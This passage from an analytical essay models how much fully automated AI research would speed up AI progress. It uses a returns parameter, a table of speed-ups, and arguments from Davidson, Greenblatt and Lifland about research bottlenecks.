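Suppose that labour and compute matter equally, that both have been growing at the same rate, and that labour grows twice as fast after automation. This makes software progress 1.5 times as fast before the loop adds anything. If *r* is 0.5, the loop doubles that to a factor of three. If software accounts for half of overall progress and growing compute for the other half, overall progress is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 times as fast. Other values of *r* give these results:

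| *r* | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4.5 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 8 |

Davidson's quick best guesses were 3.3 for software and about 2.1 overall. As the last row shows, a loop that just misses the threshold can still produce a very large speed-up. At a sceptical *r* of 0.2, the loop would add only 25% to the pace, so most of the speed-up would have to come from faster growth in labour.

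Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automation would speed up progress even without an explosion. Greenblatt's example is a run of the AI Futures Model that narrowly misses an explosion. In that run, the first year after full automation still brings a little over two years' worth of progress. AI takes slightly less than a year to go from automating AI research to beating top experts at virtually everything, which people living through it would find hard to distinguish from an explosion.

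Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue for a large speed-up without relying on a detailed model. They describe an imaginary AI company with the same total compute as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. Most people would expect this company to find fewer improvements. If they do, they should also expect a company with a huge number of very fast AI researchers to find more.

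This is a good argument for *some* speed-up, but losing labour can slow research much more than gaining labour speeds it up. With the most pessimistic of the bottleneck formulas in the section on stage 2 (ρ = −1), cutting labour to a tenth slows research by a factor of about 5.5, while multiplying labour by ten speeds it up by a factor of only 1.8. So someone could agree that the slow company would do terribly and still expect little speed-up at the fast one.

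Davidson's revision changes "2-3x" faster, in the LessWrong version, to "much" faster, which avoids a confusion that METR's report makes likely. The calculator compares automated research with research by a human workforce growing at today's rate, but METR thinks AI has already made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. A reader who took "2-3x" as an increase on the current pace would therefore expect far too much. Dividing 2.1 by 1.7 would suggest that full automation adds only about a quarter. That is probably too low, because the calculator gives a pace that a company could sustain for years, while Anthropic's current pace may include a temporary boost from a sudden increase in labour.

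The calculator also has compute growing, whereas Davidson holds it fixed when he asks about an explosion. If *r* is below 1, lasting growth in the formula depends entirely on new chips. In that case, if compute stopped growing, full automation would still greatly speed up progress at first, but the pace would gradually fall towards zero.
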